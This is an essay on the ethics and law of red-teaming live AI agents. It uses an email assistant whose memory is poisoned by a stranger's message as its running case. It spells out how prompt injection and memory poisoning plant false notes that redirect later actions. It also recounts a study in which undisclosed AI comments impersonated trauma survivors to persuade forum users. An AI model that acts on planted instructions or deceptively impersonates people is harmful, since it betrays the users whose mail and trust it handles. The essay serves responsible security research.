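# Ethical Limits on Red-Team Research Against Live AI Systems: Controlled Testing, Minimal Capability and the Disclosure of Agent Memory Flaws

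## Live systems, controlled tests and agent memory

Red-team research is the practice of attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses and get them fixed. Security teams have tested networks and software this way for decades, and researchers now apply the method to AI products. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to improve the organisation's security by showing what a successful attack would do. A company's own red team has that authority, but an academic group studying a commercial AI product often does not. The product also has users who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

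Much depends on what the experiment can reach. A live system, or production system, is a deployed service or product that people other than the researchers depend on. A controlled environment is a test setting whose machines, accounts and data all belong to the researchers and whose effects cannot reach anyone else. A setting that fails any one of these conditions is not a controlled environment.

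Suppose a small team of researchers suspects that a stranger's email can make an email assistant store a false note. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools such as email, files or a browser. It summarises its user's inbox, sends messages on request and keeps notes between sessions. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe a simple version of the attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. An attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant records the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

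Before testing anything, the team needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Here the attacker is a stranger who knows the user's email address and wants to receive mail meant for the colleague. The stranger can send messages but cannot log in. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical list of further limits. Its attacker cannot read or edit the agent's memory, change the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") or pose as the user. Torres and colleagues also consider insiders such as employees and vendors, who know the names of colleagues and projects and can write a more convincing email.

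The threat model also constrains the researchers. If they typed the false note directly into the assistant's memory, they would learn what the assistant does with one, but not whether a stranger could insert it.

The team hopes to produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real, ideally without doing any damage. The "attacker's" address can belong to the team, and the misdirected message can contain nothing anyone would mind losing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents this way in *Ring-0 by Default*, using harmless files and inert markers, which are recognisable strings that stand in for a damaging payload.

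### Four settings for a test

The team could run its test in any of four settings, which differ in how easily the test might affect somebody else.

The safest test setting is a simulation, where the mailbox, the tools and the user are all invented. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses emails and banking actions from research benchmarks, with no real bank or mailbox involved. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulated email assistant with tools for reading, searching, sending and forwarding mail, and attached several kinds of memory to it.

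A simulation depends on researchers' guesses about how a product behaves. To avoid relying on these guesses, they can install the real software on their own machines. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) used local installations of OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal-agent programs that users can run themselves. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also ran a local mail server, so that their agents fetched hostile emails over ordinary mail protocols. The agents ran in isolated containers and acted on behalf of made-up users.

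Many assistants, however, exist only as a hosted service, where the company runs the assistant and usually stores its memory. Researchers can then open their own accounts on the live service and attack only those. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had a good reason to do this in *Hidden in Memory*. Their laboratory versions of commercial assistants relied in places on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so they tried a sample of their successful attacks on the production web interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, where most of them also worked. An account opened for a test holds nobody else's secrets, but a mistake on a live service can reach the company's machines and possibly its other customers.

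The riskiest tests involve other people's accounts or data, such as when a real person's assistant reads a hostile email or the researchers retrieve something another user typed. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) avoided this while testing whether one customer of a shared model server could recover another's prompts. The researchers created both customers and used synthetic prompts as the secrets. For servers on the open internet, they looked only at passive metadata and whether the servers responded.

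Some studies combine controlled and live elements. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), simulated tools carried out every action that could change anything in the test scenarios, but the agent ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with network access. The ethics statement discloses this, so readers can at least ask what else the agent could have reached.

### What "we did not attack production" leaves open

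Papers on agent security commonly state that the researchers attacked no production system. This rules out attacks on other people's accounts. It is much less clear whether it also rules out tests through the researchers' own accounts on a hosted model, since that model is a live system that a company operates and other customers use at the same time.

In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues say they ran all experiments in locally hosted containers and simulated environments and did not target any live production environment. According to their appendix, they accessed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet through ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max subscriptions, so the models that read the hostile emails were commercial services. Both statements can be true if "production environment" means the agent and its mailbox.

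*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes "controlled environments using our own API accounts", then denies that the researchers tried to exploit production systems. But an API account is an account on a production system (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). *Bad Memory* (2026) discloses more. Its user was fictional and its experiments ran in a sandbox, but it concedes that some of them might test the boundaries of acceptable-use policies, which apply only because the experiments used a provider's service. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a "controlled research setting" in their ethics appendix, although the same paper reports the tests on production websites.

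This probably doesn't matter very much for a bare model call, because the provider only receives and returns text while the poisoned memory files stay in the researchers' container. It matters a good deal more when the service also keeps the memory, because the false note then sits on the company's computers and the researchers can manage it only with the controls the company provides. Besides whether the system is in production, a reader therefore needs to know whose computer runs the model, whose computer holds the memory, who owns the account and which other people's assistants load from the same store.

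Li and colleagues ran software in containers on their own machines, using their own accounts. They also separate runs that called a commercial model from runs that used a scripted stand-in and needed no outside connection. But their statement that the work "attacks no service we do not own" is true only if sending test prompts to a commercial model does not count as attacking it.

### How an agent's memory works

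A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. It works from its context window, the text in front of it at that moment. Dash and colleagues distinguish this short-term memory from long-term, or persistent, memory, which an agent saves in one session and loads in later ones. Persistent memory has three parts in their account: a store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it. Pulipaka and colleagues express the whole cycle in two lines:

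M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first session the user submits U, which includes any document or email that comes with the request. The write function W adds to the existing memory M, producing M′. In a later session the user submits a new request, U′. The retrieval function R selects entries from M′, and the model G produces its response y from U′ and those entries. The hostile email is part of U but not of U′, so it can affect y only through what W stored in M′.

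The mail assistant's cycle begins when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The assistant reads the stranger's email, which adds the email's text to the context window alongside the system prompt and the user's request. The model receives all of this as one sequence, with no structural division between instructions and data.

Next comes the write. Dash and colleagues identify four routes into memory:

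- Text in the context explicitly tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model decides that the new text qualifies.
- The agent condenses its history into memory when the context window fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a task it has finished into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit request determines what goes into the store. On the other routes, the model selects what to save, and the email's author has to influence that selection. In some products, a separate memory manager monitors the conversation and selects what to save.

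The assistant then stores the note. OpenClaw uses readable text files, while other systems use databases that an ordinary user cannot easily inspect. In a later session, some assistants load every memory, some search for entries that resemble the new request, and some let a second model choose. Zhang and colleagues point out that a note in one of an agent's core files enters every future session, whereas a note in a dated log may go unused. Finally, when the user asks the assistant to send a draft to the colleague, it fills in the stranger's address.

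The attack can fail at any of these steps, so researchers have reason to check each one separately. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) records whether a write happened, whether the stored text kept its hostile meaning, whether the agent recalled and adopted it, and whether an external consequence followed. In the paper's example, an attacker puts a payment instruction in a supplier's PDF and marks it as valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but drops the date. On 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account, relying on a note that looks like any other supplier preference.

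### Memory poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that influences its later behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites a similar definition from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. In that definition, OWASP stresses that the corruption is persistent.

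In practice, memory poisoning can give an attacker longer-lasting influence than prompt injection. An injected instruction must be in the context window each time it takes effect, as Dash and colleagues note, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia makes the same contrast in an interview for O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). The effect of an injection usually ends with the conversation, but a planted fact may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

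When an attack "ends with the session", it no longer controls the agent, but any email the agent sent under its control stays sent. Sessions can also reopen. Li and colleagues found that web content a coding agent had fetched remained in the session's transcript after the task was over, and such agents reload their transcripts when a user resumes a session.

The two attacks overlap, since an attacker may use prompt injection to write to the memory. In that case, the email contains an instruction to save the note, and the assistant follows it. But memory poisoning can also work without any instruction. Dash and colleagues describe attacks that present a false fact in a form the agent is already likely to keep, so a filter that looks for commands would not detect them. One example is "My address has changed," which a useful assistant should record when it is true.

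### Why the proof leaves something behind

A researcher can demonstrate an ordinary prompt injection by getting the agent to print a harmless word and then closing the session. To demonstrate memory poisoning, the researcher must plant a false note, leave it there and return in a later session, because the flaw is that the note persists after the first session ends.

In the meantime the note is active, and the next session may begin without the researcher. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that start on a schedule, check the inbox and act in the background using the same memory they use in conversation. The researcher also can't rely on the note losing its effect over time, because in the simulated assistant that Piet and colleagues built, planted entries could still take effect after 100 ordinary sessions.

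Deleting an agent's memory completely is difficult. When Li and colleagues deleted a memory file, its text survived in the session transcript. They also found that a note in the user-level file loads in every project, so a careless test in one folder can affect unrelated work. When Chen and colleagues had agents repair their own memories, the agents neutralised the hostile content and kept all the required legitimate notes in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Researchers who own the container can do better by discarding it and starting from a clean copy. They cannot do this on a hosted service, and Piet and colleagues observe that some memory stores give users no way to see their contents.

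Shared memory increases these risks. Some agents serve several people, or several other agents, from one store, and *SuperLocalMemory* lists false entries in shared memory among the main forms of poisoning. Dash and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues leave multi-user memory outside their studies, so their results offer little evidence of how far a planted note would spread between users. If the mail assistant's vendor pools notes across a workplace, a false address that the team plants through its own test account could redirect a co-worker's mail. The team would not own the store behind its account, and it may have no way of learning from outside how the vendor keeps users' notes apart.

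## Deciding whether an experiment may touch a live system

If a team cannot tell whose mail a planted note might redirect, it has to decide whether to plant the note at all. Security researchers usually start from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), which adapts an older guide to medical and behavioural research for computer and network research. It sets out four principles but no specific rule about live systems, so researchers have to work out what the principles imply for a particular test.

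### The Menlo Report

The report grew out of a dispute over botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, trace the dispute to 2009, when network researchers disagreed about whether they could ethically infiltrate a botnet to study it. The owners of the hijacked computers had not consented to the research, and a single botnet could include hundreds of thousands of machines. A working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) met over sixteen months. The public could comment on a draft through DHS's *Submission for Review and Comment* (2011), and the final version appeared in August 2012.

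Three of the principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the guide behind US rules on human research. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which usually requires their informed consent. Dittrich and Kenneally extend this principle to people a study affects but does not target, such as a co-worker whose mail is misdirected because of a planted note.

Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing a study's probable harms against its probable benefits. Only benefits to society count here, so a publication for the researchers cannot offset a risk to someone else. Justice concerns who carries the burden. The report rules out choosing people for convenience, such as testing an attack on users of an assistant's free version because they are easiest to reach.

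The working group added respect for law and public interest. Researchers should check which laws apply to them, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for what they do.

The report also changes the test for whether a study needs ethical scrutiny. Dittrich and Kenneally look at whether the activity could harm a human, even one several steps removed from it. US rules instead look at whether the study has human subjects, meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Under that definition, someone attacking a piece of software can easily conclude that the study has no human subjects.

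Consent is not always possible, and US rules let an ethics board waive it under four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Where appropriate, the researchers inform people afterwards.

An unannounced test on strangers' email assistants would have trouble meeting the first condition, since private mail could go to the wrong person. It might also fail the third, because the team can open its own accounts.

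DHS has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it, according to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). This has little immediate effect, because the report was only ever guidance and leading conferences still refer authors to it. But it leaves the field relying on a 2012 text written long before researchers had to consider an agent's memory. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that only 36 named the report, although 251 discussed matters that fit its principles.

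### When consequences and rights disagree

Beneficence and respect for persons can conflict. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, explain this conflict using two families of moral theory. In consequentialist ethics, the right action is the one whose results have the best balance of benefits over harms. Deontological ethics is based on duties and rights, and in the strict version that Kohno and colleagues use, violating one person's rights is wrong even if many others benefit.

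They construct a case in which the two disagree. Researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device, and nobody can fix it because the manufacturer has gone out of business. The device adds ten years to a patient's life. They stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw and that publishing it would teach the security field nothing new. If the researchers disclose it, some patients may have the device removed or refuse to get one, and others will fear an attack that never comes.

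A consequentialist would keep the flaw secret, since disclosure does only harm. A deontologist would disclose it because patients have a right to make an informed decision about their own bodies, even if most of them would rather not know. Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is correct. They also admit that the case is artificial, and that with a realistic chance of attack, the consequentialist would have to compare probabilities and the deontologist would have to consider the rights of patients put at risk by disclosure.

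A similar conflict can arise over a live test. Suppose the team could plant a trivial false note in a thousand strangers' assistants, delete it within an hour, and use the results to persuade the vendor to protect ten million customers. The expected benefits might well exceed the harms, but the strangers could still fairly complain that nobody asked them before altering what their assistants remember.

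Researchers could easily pick whichever theory permits the experiment they already want to run. Kohno and colleagues warn against this and recommend working through both before deciding. If both permit a test, the case for it is stronger. If only the consequentialist analysis permits it, the researchers should at least say whose rights they are overriding and why. In the example of the thousand strangers, I would accept the consequentialist answer only with strong evidence that it would be very difficult for the team to get the same result from its own accounts.

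### What the USENIX clause requires

USENIX, an association that runs several major computing conferences, has a clause on live experiments without informed consent in its call for papers for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, but does not forbid them. The clause covers tests of web services and of APIs that give access to models the public cannot otherwise inspect, so it applies to a researcher who attacks a commercial assistant through their own account. A statement that nobody attacked a production system would not be enough to satisfy the clause.

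Researchers must first analyse what could go wrong for the provider. USENIX mentions using up computing time and human effort, and corrupting the system's state. With the mail assistant, the vendor's security staff might spend an afternoon investigating a suspicious email. The planted note is itself a deliberate change to the system's state.

The analysis must also cover people who use the same service for ordinary purposes. For the mail assistant, the risk to these people depends mainly on whether the vendor pools notes from different accounts.

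Researchers have to look for ways to reduce even small risks, including methods that are harder to carry out, so inconvenience is a poor reason for going straight to the live product. The team might have to spend weeks building a local version of the assistant, or ask the vendor for an isolated test account and wait for a reply. It should also consider scaling the experiment down. One account and one planted note can show that the flaw exists. Measuring a precise success rate might take hundreds of attempts, but the team could make most of them on its own machines.

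Finally, the paper must explain why the live experiment was necessary, what the researchers did to limit the harm, which risks remained and why they could not remove them. The duty to state the remaining risks is new since the USENIX guidelines for 2025. In the mail-assistant study, the team might report that it deleted the note through the product's settings page but could not check whether the vendor's servers kept a copy.

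USENIX does not accept a similar earlier experiment as sufficient justification for a new one, because the benefits may be smaller the second time and the technology may have changed. Approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people at US universities, is not enough either, since these boards often know little about computer security. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, run the experiment anyway and then write about how others might avoid it.

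### The case against live tests

The argument for staying away from live systems has three premises:

1. The people who depend on the system have not agreed to the experiment.
2. The researchers cannot predict how far its effects will spread.
3. A controlled test would answer the same question at less risk.

If all three premises are true, a live test exposes people to a risk they did not accept and that the researchers did not need to create. But the premises are not equally true of every live test.

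The lack of consent is clearest when the test uses other people's accounts. When the team uses its own account, the account holder has agreed, but the provider and its other customers may not have. Dittrich and Kenneally suggest that a network or platform owner can sometimes consent on behalf of customers whom researchers cannot practicably ask. However, a vendor can much more plausibly agree to extra load on its servers than to let researchers misdirect a customer's private mail. One member of a group also cannot consent for the rest, so an employee who volunteers a work account has not obtained the agreement of everyone who writes to it.

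Unpredictable spread is a particular worry with persistent memory, especially where several assistants may share a memory store. Careful preparation does not always prevent harm. In one hypothetical case from Kohno and colleagues, researchers test extensively to prevent crashes before they scan the internet, but the scan still crashes insulin pumps in hospitals. In another, researchers know that their scan might crash machines, run it anyway, and are lucky. Their luck does not make the decision a good one, because they had to make it before they knew the outcome.

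Still, the team can investigate whether a particular system is unpredictable. The vendor may document whether each account has its own memory store, or may answer if asked. Dittrich and Kenneally also recommend comparing a study's risks with those people meet in ordinary computer use. One more deceptive email in the team's own test inbox adds almost nothing to the spam that a mail provider already handles. A false note in a memory store is much harder to compare with an ordinary risk if the team doesn't know which accounts share the store.

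Whether a safer substitute exists depends on the research question. A team can use its own machines to test whether an agent can mistake a stranger's claim for a fact worth saving, but a copy built from guesses cannot show whether one company's hosted assistant does so. Pulipaka and colleagues faced this problem when they tried their laboratory attacks on commercial websites. Even then, running a controlled test first can reduce the live testing needed, and Hantke and colleagues note that the literature on security ethics often favours this order.

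### The case for live tests

Those who favour live tests can reply that real conditions differ from laboratory ones. A hosted assistant may have filters that the researchers' copy lacks, or a hidden memory manager that makes it easier to attack. This is a good reason to check a laboratory result against the product, and a later section covers the evidence. It is a much weaker reason to involve strangers, because the team can usually observe the real product's behaviour with its own account. An email assistant processes a hostile message the same way whether or not the account's owner has agreed to the test.

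A second reply is that vendors dismiss laboratory results. A company can always say that the researchers attacked their own imitation of its product, and customers stay exposed while the two sides argue. But one successful demonstration on a test account answers that objection. The vendor can also repeat the experiment on its internal systems, where it can inspect the memory and restore it afterwards. If the vendor rejects the demonstration and refuses to repeat the experiment, attacking its customers would harm people who had no part in that decision.

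The third reply is that attackers accept no such limits. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that state-sponsored hackers and criminal groups do not answer to review boards, and fear that ethics requirements could discourage research and leave defenders further behind. Dittrich and Kenneally share part of this concern because they think refusing to accept any risk endangers useful research.

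This is a sound argument for studying attacks that criminals might use, but it doesn't follow that researchers must try those attacks on people who haven't agreed. If attackers' lack of restraint were sufficient justification, researchers could steal real passwords or shut down a real hospital. Davis and colleagues do not go that far. They want researchers to weigh harms to actual stakeholders, and reviewers to stop objecting to exaggerated hypothetical harms.

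The arguments for live tests therefore support a small check on the researchers' own accounts, after controlled tests have left a question that researchers can answer only by testing the live product. They support experiments on other people much less strongly.

### The hypocrite commits

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system, by disguising them as improvements. Linux developers email proposed code changes, called patches, to maintainers for review. The researchers called their deceptive patches "hypocrite commits". Machek (2021), in a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, quotes an investigation by the project's advisory board, which found that the researchers had sent the patches under false identities. The maintainers did not know they were part of an experiment.

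The researchers later defended their purpose but not their method, saying in the apology quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* that they had wanted to find weaknesses in the patching process and ways to fix them. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the experiment consisted of only four patches, one of which turned out to be valid. None got past review, so no flaw reached anyone's computer.

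The researchers had not obtained approval from their review board beforehand. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the researchers consulted the board after being advised to during peer review, and that it ruled the work was not human-subjects research. The wording of the US definition may help explain the ruling, because a board could regard the study as being about a review process rather than the reviewers. But the researchers interacted with maintainers by email and wanted to measure their responses. Kohno and colleagues conclude that both the researchers and the board missed the connection to human subjects.

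Four other researchers complained to the chairs of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper. One of them, in a reader comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), argued that this was plainly research on people and that wasting their time without consent was a harm. Maintainers had spent effort on patches that the submitters knew were bad. The deception also damaged trust, which the project depends on because reviewers cannot check every contribution as though its author were hostile.

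The deceptive study had consequences well beyond its four patches. In April 2021, after it had ended, another Minnesota researcher submitted a faulty patch produced by an experimental code-analysis tool. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* explains that kernel developers suspected the study was still running. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then had to re-examine the university's earlier contributions and eventually kept most of them. The study's researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

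The technical precautions worked, but the study harmed people whom the researchers had apparently not considered, including colleagues at their own university. The researchers could have made the study safer by asking the project's leaders for permission, agreeing with them on a way to stop any bad patch, and telling the reviewers afterwards. A board would still have had to consider the deception, because the reviewers would not have consented in advance, but someone responsible for the live system would have known about the test.

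### The Reddit persuasion study

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more elaborate experiment on people who did not know about it. To test how well language models could change opinions in ordinary online discussion, they used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months ending in 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented character, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers also had a model infer traits such as a user's age, gender and political views from that user's earlier posts.

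The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. People might have argued differently if they had known they were talking to a machine, so asking for consent in advance could have spoiled the result. The researchers said they had checked the comments for harmful content before posting them. They also had a university ethics review, and they told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it was over.

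The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people who came to the forum to talk to other people. A user who described a painful experience might have received a reply from a fictitious survivor of the same experience. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users. That method could compare how persuasive human and AI arguments were, but it could not measure how people respond in a live conversation. Researchers could have recruited willing participants to study that.

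The ethics committee had recommended that the researchers inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

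Realism is a stronger argument for live testing here than it is for an email assistant, because people can behave differently when they know about an experiment. But it does not show that the researchers needed invented trauma survivors or personal profiles. Both increased the harm to users, and the team could have studied much about AI persuasion without either.

### A stakeholder analysis of the mail assistant

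A stakeholder analysis lists everyone a study may affect, with the harms, benefits and rights at stake for each. Davis and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or interact with it, from indirect ones, whom it may affect later. They recommend starting the list when the team first sets its goals and revisiting it as the design changes.

Kohno and colleagues describe a method, ethics modelling, for turning the list into a decision. For each stakeholder, the team writes down what the study could affect, such as the privacy of their mail or the accuracy of their assistant's memory. The team then records the benefits and harms of each possible decision, and the rights it would support or violate. It does this twice, once assuming that no attacker appears and once assuming that one does.

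The second pass can reveal risks that the team would otherwise miss. Suppose the planted note contains an email address at a domain the team has rented for the study. Nothing happens while the team controls the domain. If the rental lapses and the note is still there, a stranger could register the domain and receive any mail sent to that address.

For the mail assistant, the direct stakeholders are the researchers, the vendor and anyone whose account the test uses. The indirect stakeholders include co-workers who share a memory store, people who correspond with the account's owner, and future users whom a repair would protect. The team should also consider its junior members, because a student who opens the test account in their own name may personally lose access to the service or receive a lawyer's letter.

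| Test setting | Who could come to harm | Rights at stake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model's provider, through computing costs | Few, if all the data is invented | Run the test |
| Real software on the team's machines | Outsiders, if a message escapes | Privacy of anyone whose real data enters the test | Run it with invented data and no route for outside mail |
| The team's accounts on the hosted service | The vendor's staff, and other customers if they share memory | The vendor's control of its service, and other customers' privacy | Run it only if the accounts are isolated and a question remains |
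| Other people's accounts | Account owners and everyone who writes to them | Consent, privacy and control over the assistant | Do not run it |

The team should run the simulation first. Its cost is limited, mainly to the computing time the team buys from a model provider. The benefit is also limited, because the result concerns an invented assistant, but it may be enough to show that the attack is not worth pursuing.

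The team can next run the test on a local installation if its mailboxes, correspondents and secrets are all fictitious and the misdirected message goes to a mail server that the team controls. If the assistant calls a commercial model, the model's provider is still a minor stakeholder, but the test can go ahead.

The team should use the hosted service only if local tests leave an important question about the actual product unanswered, the vendor's terms or permission allow the test, and there is good evidence that no other customer loads memory from the test account. The team should be able to find and delete the planted note, and it should keep control of the receiving address for as long as the note might survive. If the vendor pools memory across a workplace, the team can ask for a separate workspace with no other members, and it should not plant the note without one or an equivalent assurance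 from the vendor.

The team can reproduce the flaw without using other people's accounts, because the flaw is in the assistant. Tests on those accounts would be the most realistic, but the extra realism mostly concerns the people and their mail. Even a volunteer's everyday account contains messages from people who have not volunteered, so a willing participant should use a new account with invented correspondents. The team should then judge the test by the rules for its own accounts.

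## Permission under law, terms of service and safe harbours

A team that uses its own account to test an assistant has the company's permission only for ordinary use, and the terms of service may forbid the test. A test can break those terms without breaking any law. Companies can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise made in advance not to punish good-faith research within stated limits.

### The US anti-hacking law

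The main US statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Many of its offences involve entering a computer "without authorization", or "exceeding" permission to use one part of it by entering another. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms alone counted as either. The Supreme Court narrowed the second kind of offence in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the Justice Department revised its charging policy in 2022.

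Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy of May 2022, prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding their access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as accounts or databases. The person must have entered an area that was closed to them in all circumstances, and must have known the facts that made the entry unauthorised. Terms of service do not create such a division. The department says it could, for example, charge a user who is permitted to open only their own account on a shared service but opens someone else's.

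A team that plants a note in its own assistant's memory stays within its own area. Memory shared by co-workers is harder to judge. If the vendor's software never separates their notes, the team may not be crossing any boundary, although a co-worker could still lose mail. If the software does separate them and the team deliberately gets a note into a co-worker's area, the team looks much more like the user in the department's example.

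The CFAA also makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer by sending it information or code, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. The policy's limits on access charges do not cover this offence. A false note planted in a stranger's assistant might therefore count as damage even if the sender never logged in. If the team tests in its own account, only its own data should be at risk.

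### What counts as good-faith research

Under US Department of Justice policy, prosecutors should decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if the evidence shows that the defendant conducted, and intended to conduct, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), uses the same wording. Each clause of the definition is relevant to a study of agent memory.

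The researcher must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction. Someone who tests an assistant's memory and also copies a competitor's files has a second purpose and loses the protection.

To meet the definition, the research must examine a "security flaw or vulnerability". A stored note that diverts a user's mail easily qualifies, but some AI safety research, such as work on a model's tendency to give biased or offensive answers, may not.

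The work must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "any" sets a high standard, but "designed" emphasises the plan, so an accident in a careful test need not disqualify the work. A dated plan listing the accounts, the harmless contents of the note and the method of removing it would be useful evidence. The clause does not mention harm to the company, although prosecutors consider the effect on victims separately.

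Finally, the researcher must use the resulting information "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of device or service, or of its users. Because the condition says "primarily" rather than "solely", the researcher can also benefit secondarily from a publication or a bounty. Research meant to protect users of mail assistants generally, rather than one vendor's customers, also meets this condition. The department's example of bad faith is looking for flaws to extort the owner.

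The federal charging policy offers limited protection because it is internal guidance that a defendant cannot enforce in court. It also does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, according to an article on Mondaq, so a vendor could still sue. It does not change state computer-crime laws either.

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. The bills regulate developers, and one Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might respond by blocking requests from legitimate researchers too.

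### Copyright and the refused AI exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. The Register of Copyrights recommends one only when most of the evidence supports it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule (2024). An exemption already covers research into security flaws.

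In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exemption, for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, but the Office refused. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the harms the researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, had supported an exemption. The Office's Suzy Wilson says in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

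The Register's reasoning is partly persuasive. When an AI company closes a researcher's account, it relies on its contract and its control of the service, and a copyright exemption would not require it to reopen the account. But the refusal leaves some legal uncertainty. A team that reads its own assistant's replies probably doesn't bypass a digital lock. If it broke the encryption on the vendor's app to learn how the memory works, it would need to check that the existing security exemption covered this.

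### Britain and the European Union

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* protects computer material against unauthorised access and modification. A planted note is a modification, so a British team depends heavily on the owner's permission. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add a statutory defence that researchers could raise in court. The government announced the reform in May 2026.

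The proposed UK defence would do little for a study of agent memory flaws. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the defence, who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would also have to run the tests personally, and the proposals did not address tests by AI agents. Officials reportedly fear that criminals would hide behind a broader defence. The Home Office said it was still refining the plan.

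The EU has no single safe harbour for researchers, so protection depends on national law. Portugal adopted a safe harbour in Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) explains that the law can protect good-faith researchers even without the system owner's explicit authorisation. They must use proportionate methods, report the flaw immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

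Some of the Portuguese conditions fit memory poisoning badly. Researchers may not alter data or use phishing or social engineering, and the mail-assistant test arguably does both. The team can argue that it deceived no person and changed only its own data if it owns both accounts, but not if it tests on a stranger's account. Bounty hunters also face uncertainty because Woolslayer describes a ban on improper financial gain, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a ban on seeking any economic advantage. A team that hopes for a reward should ask a Portuguese lawyer which reading is right.

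### What it costs to break the terms

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its users. Breaking the law can lead to prosecution or a damages claim, but a user who breaks only the terms is much more likely to lose the account. The company could also sue for breach of contract. The Justice Department makes the same distinction in its policy, under which it would not prosecute someone merely for using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms.

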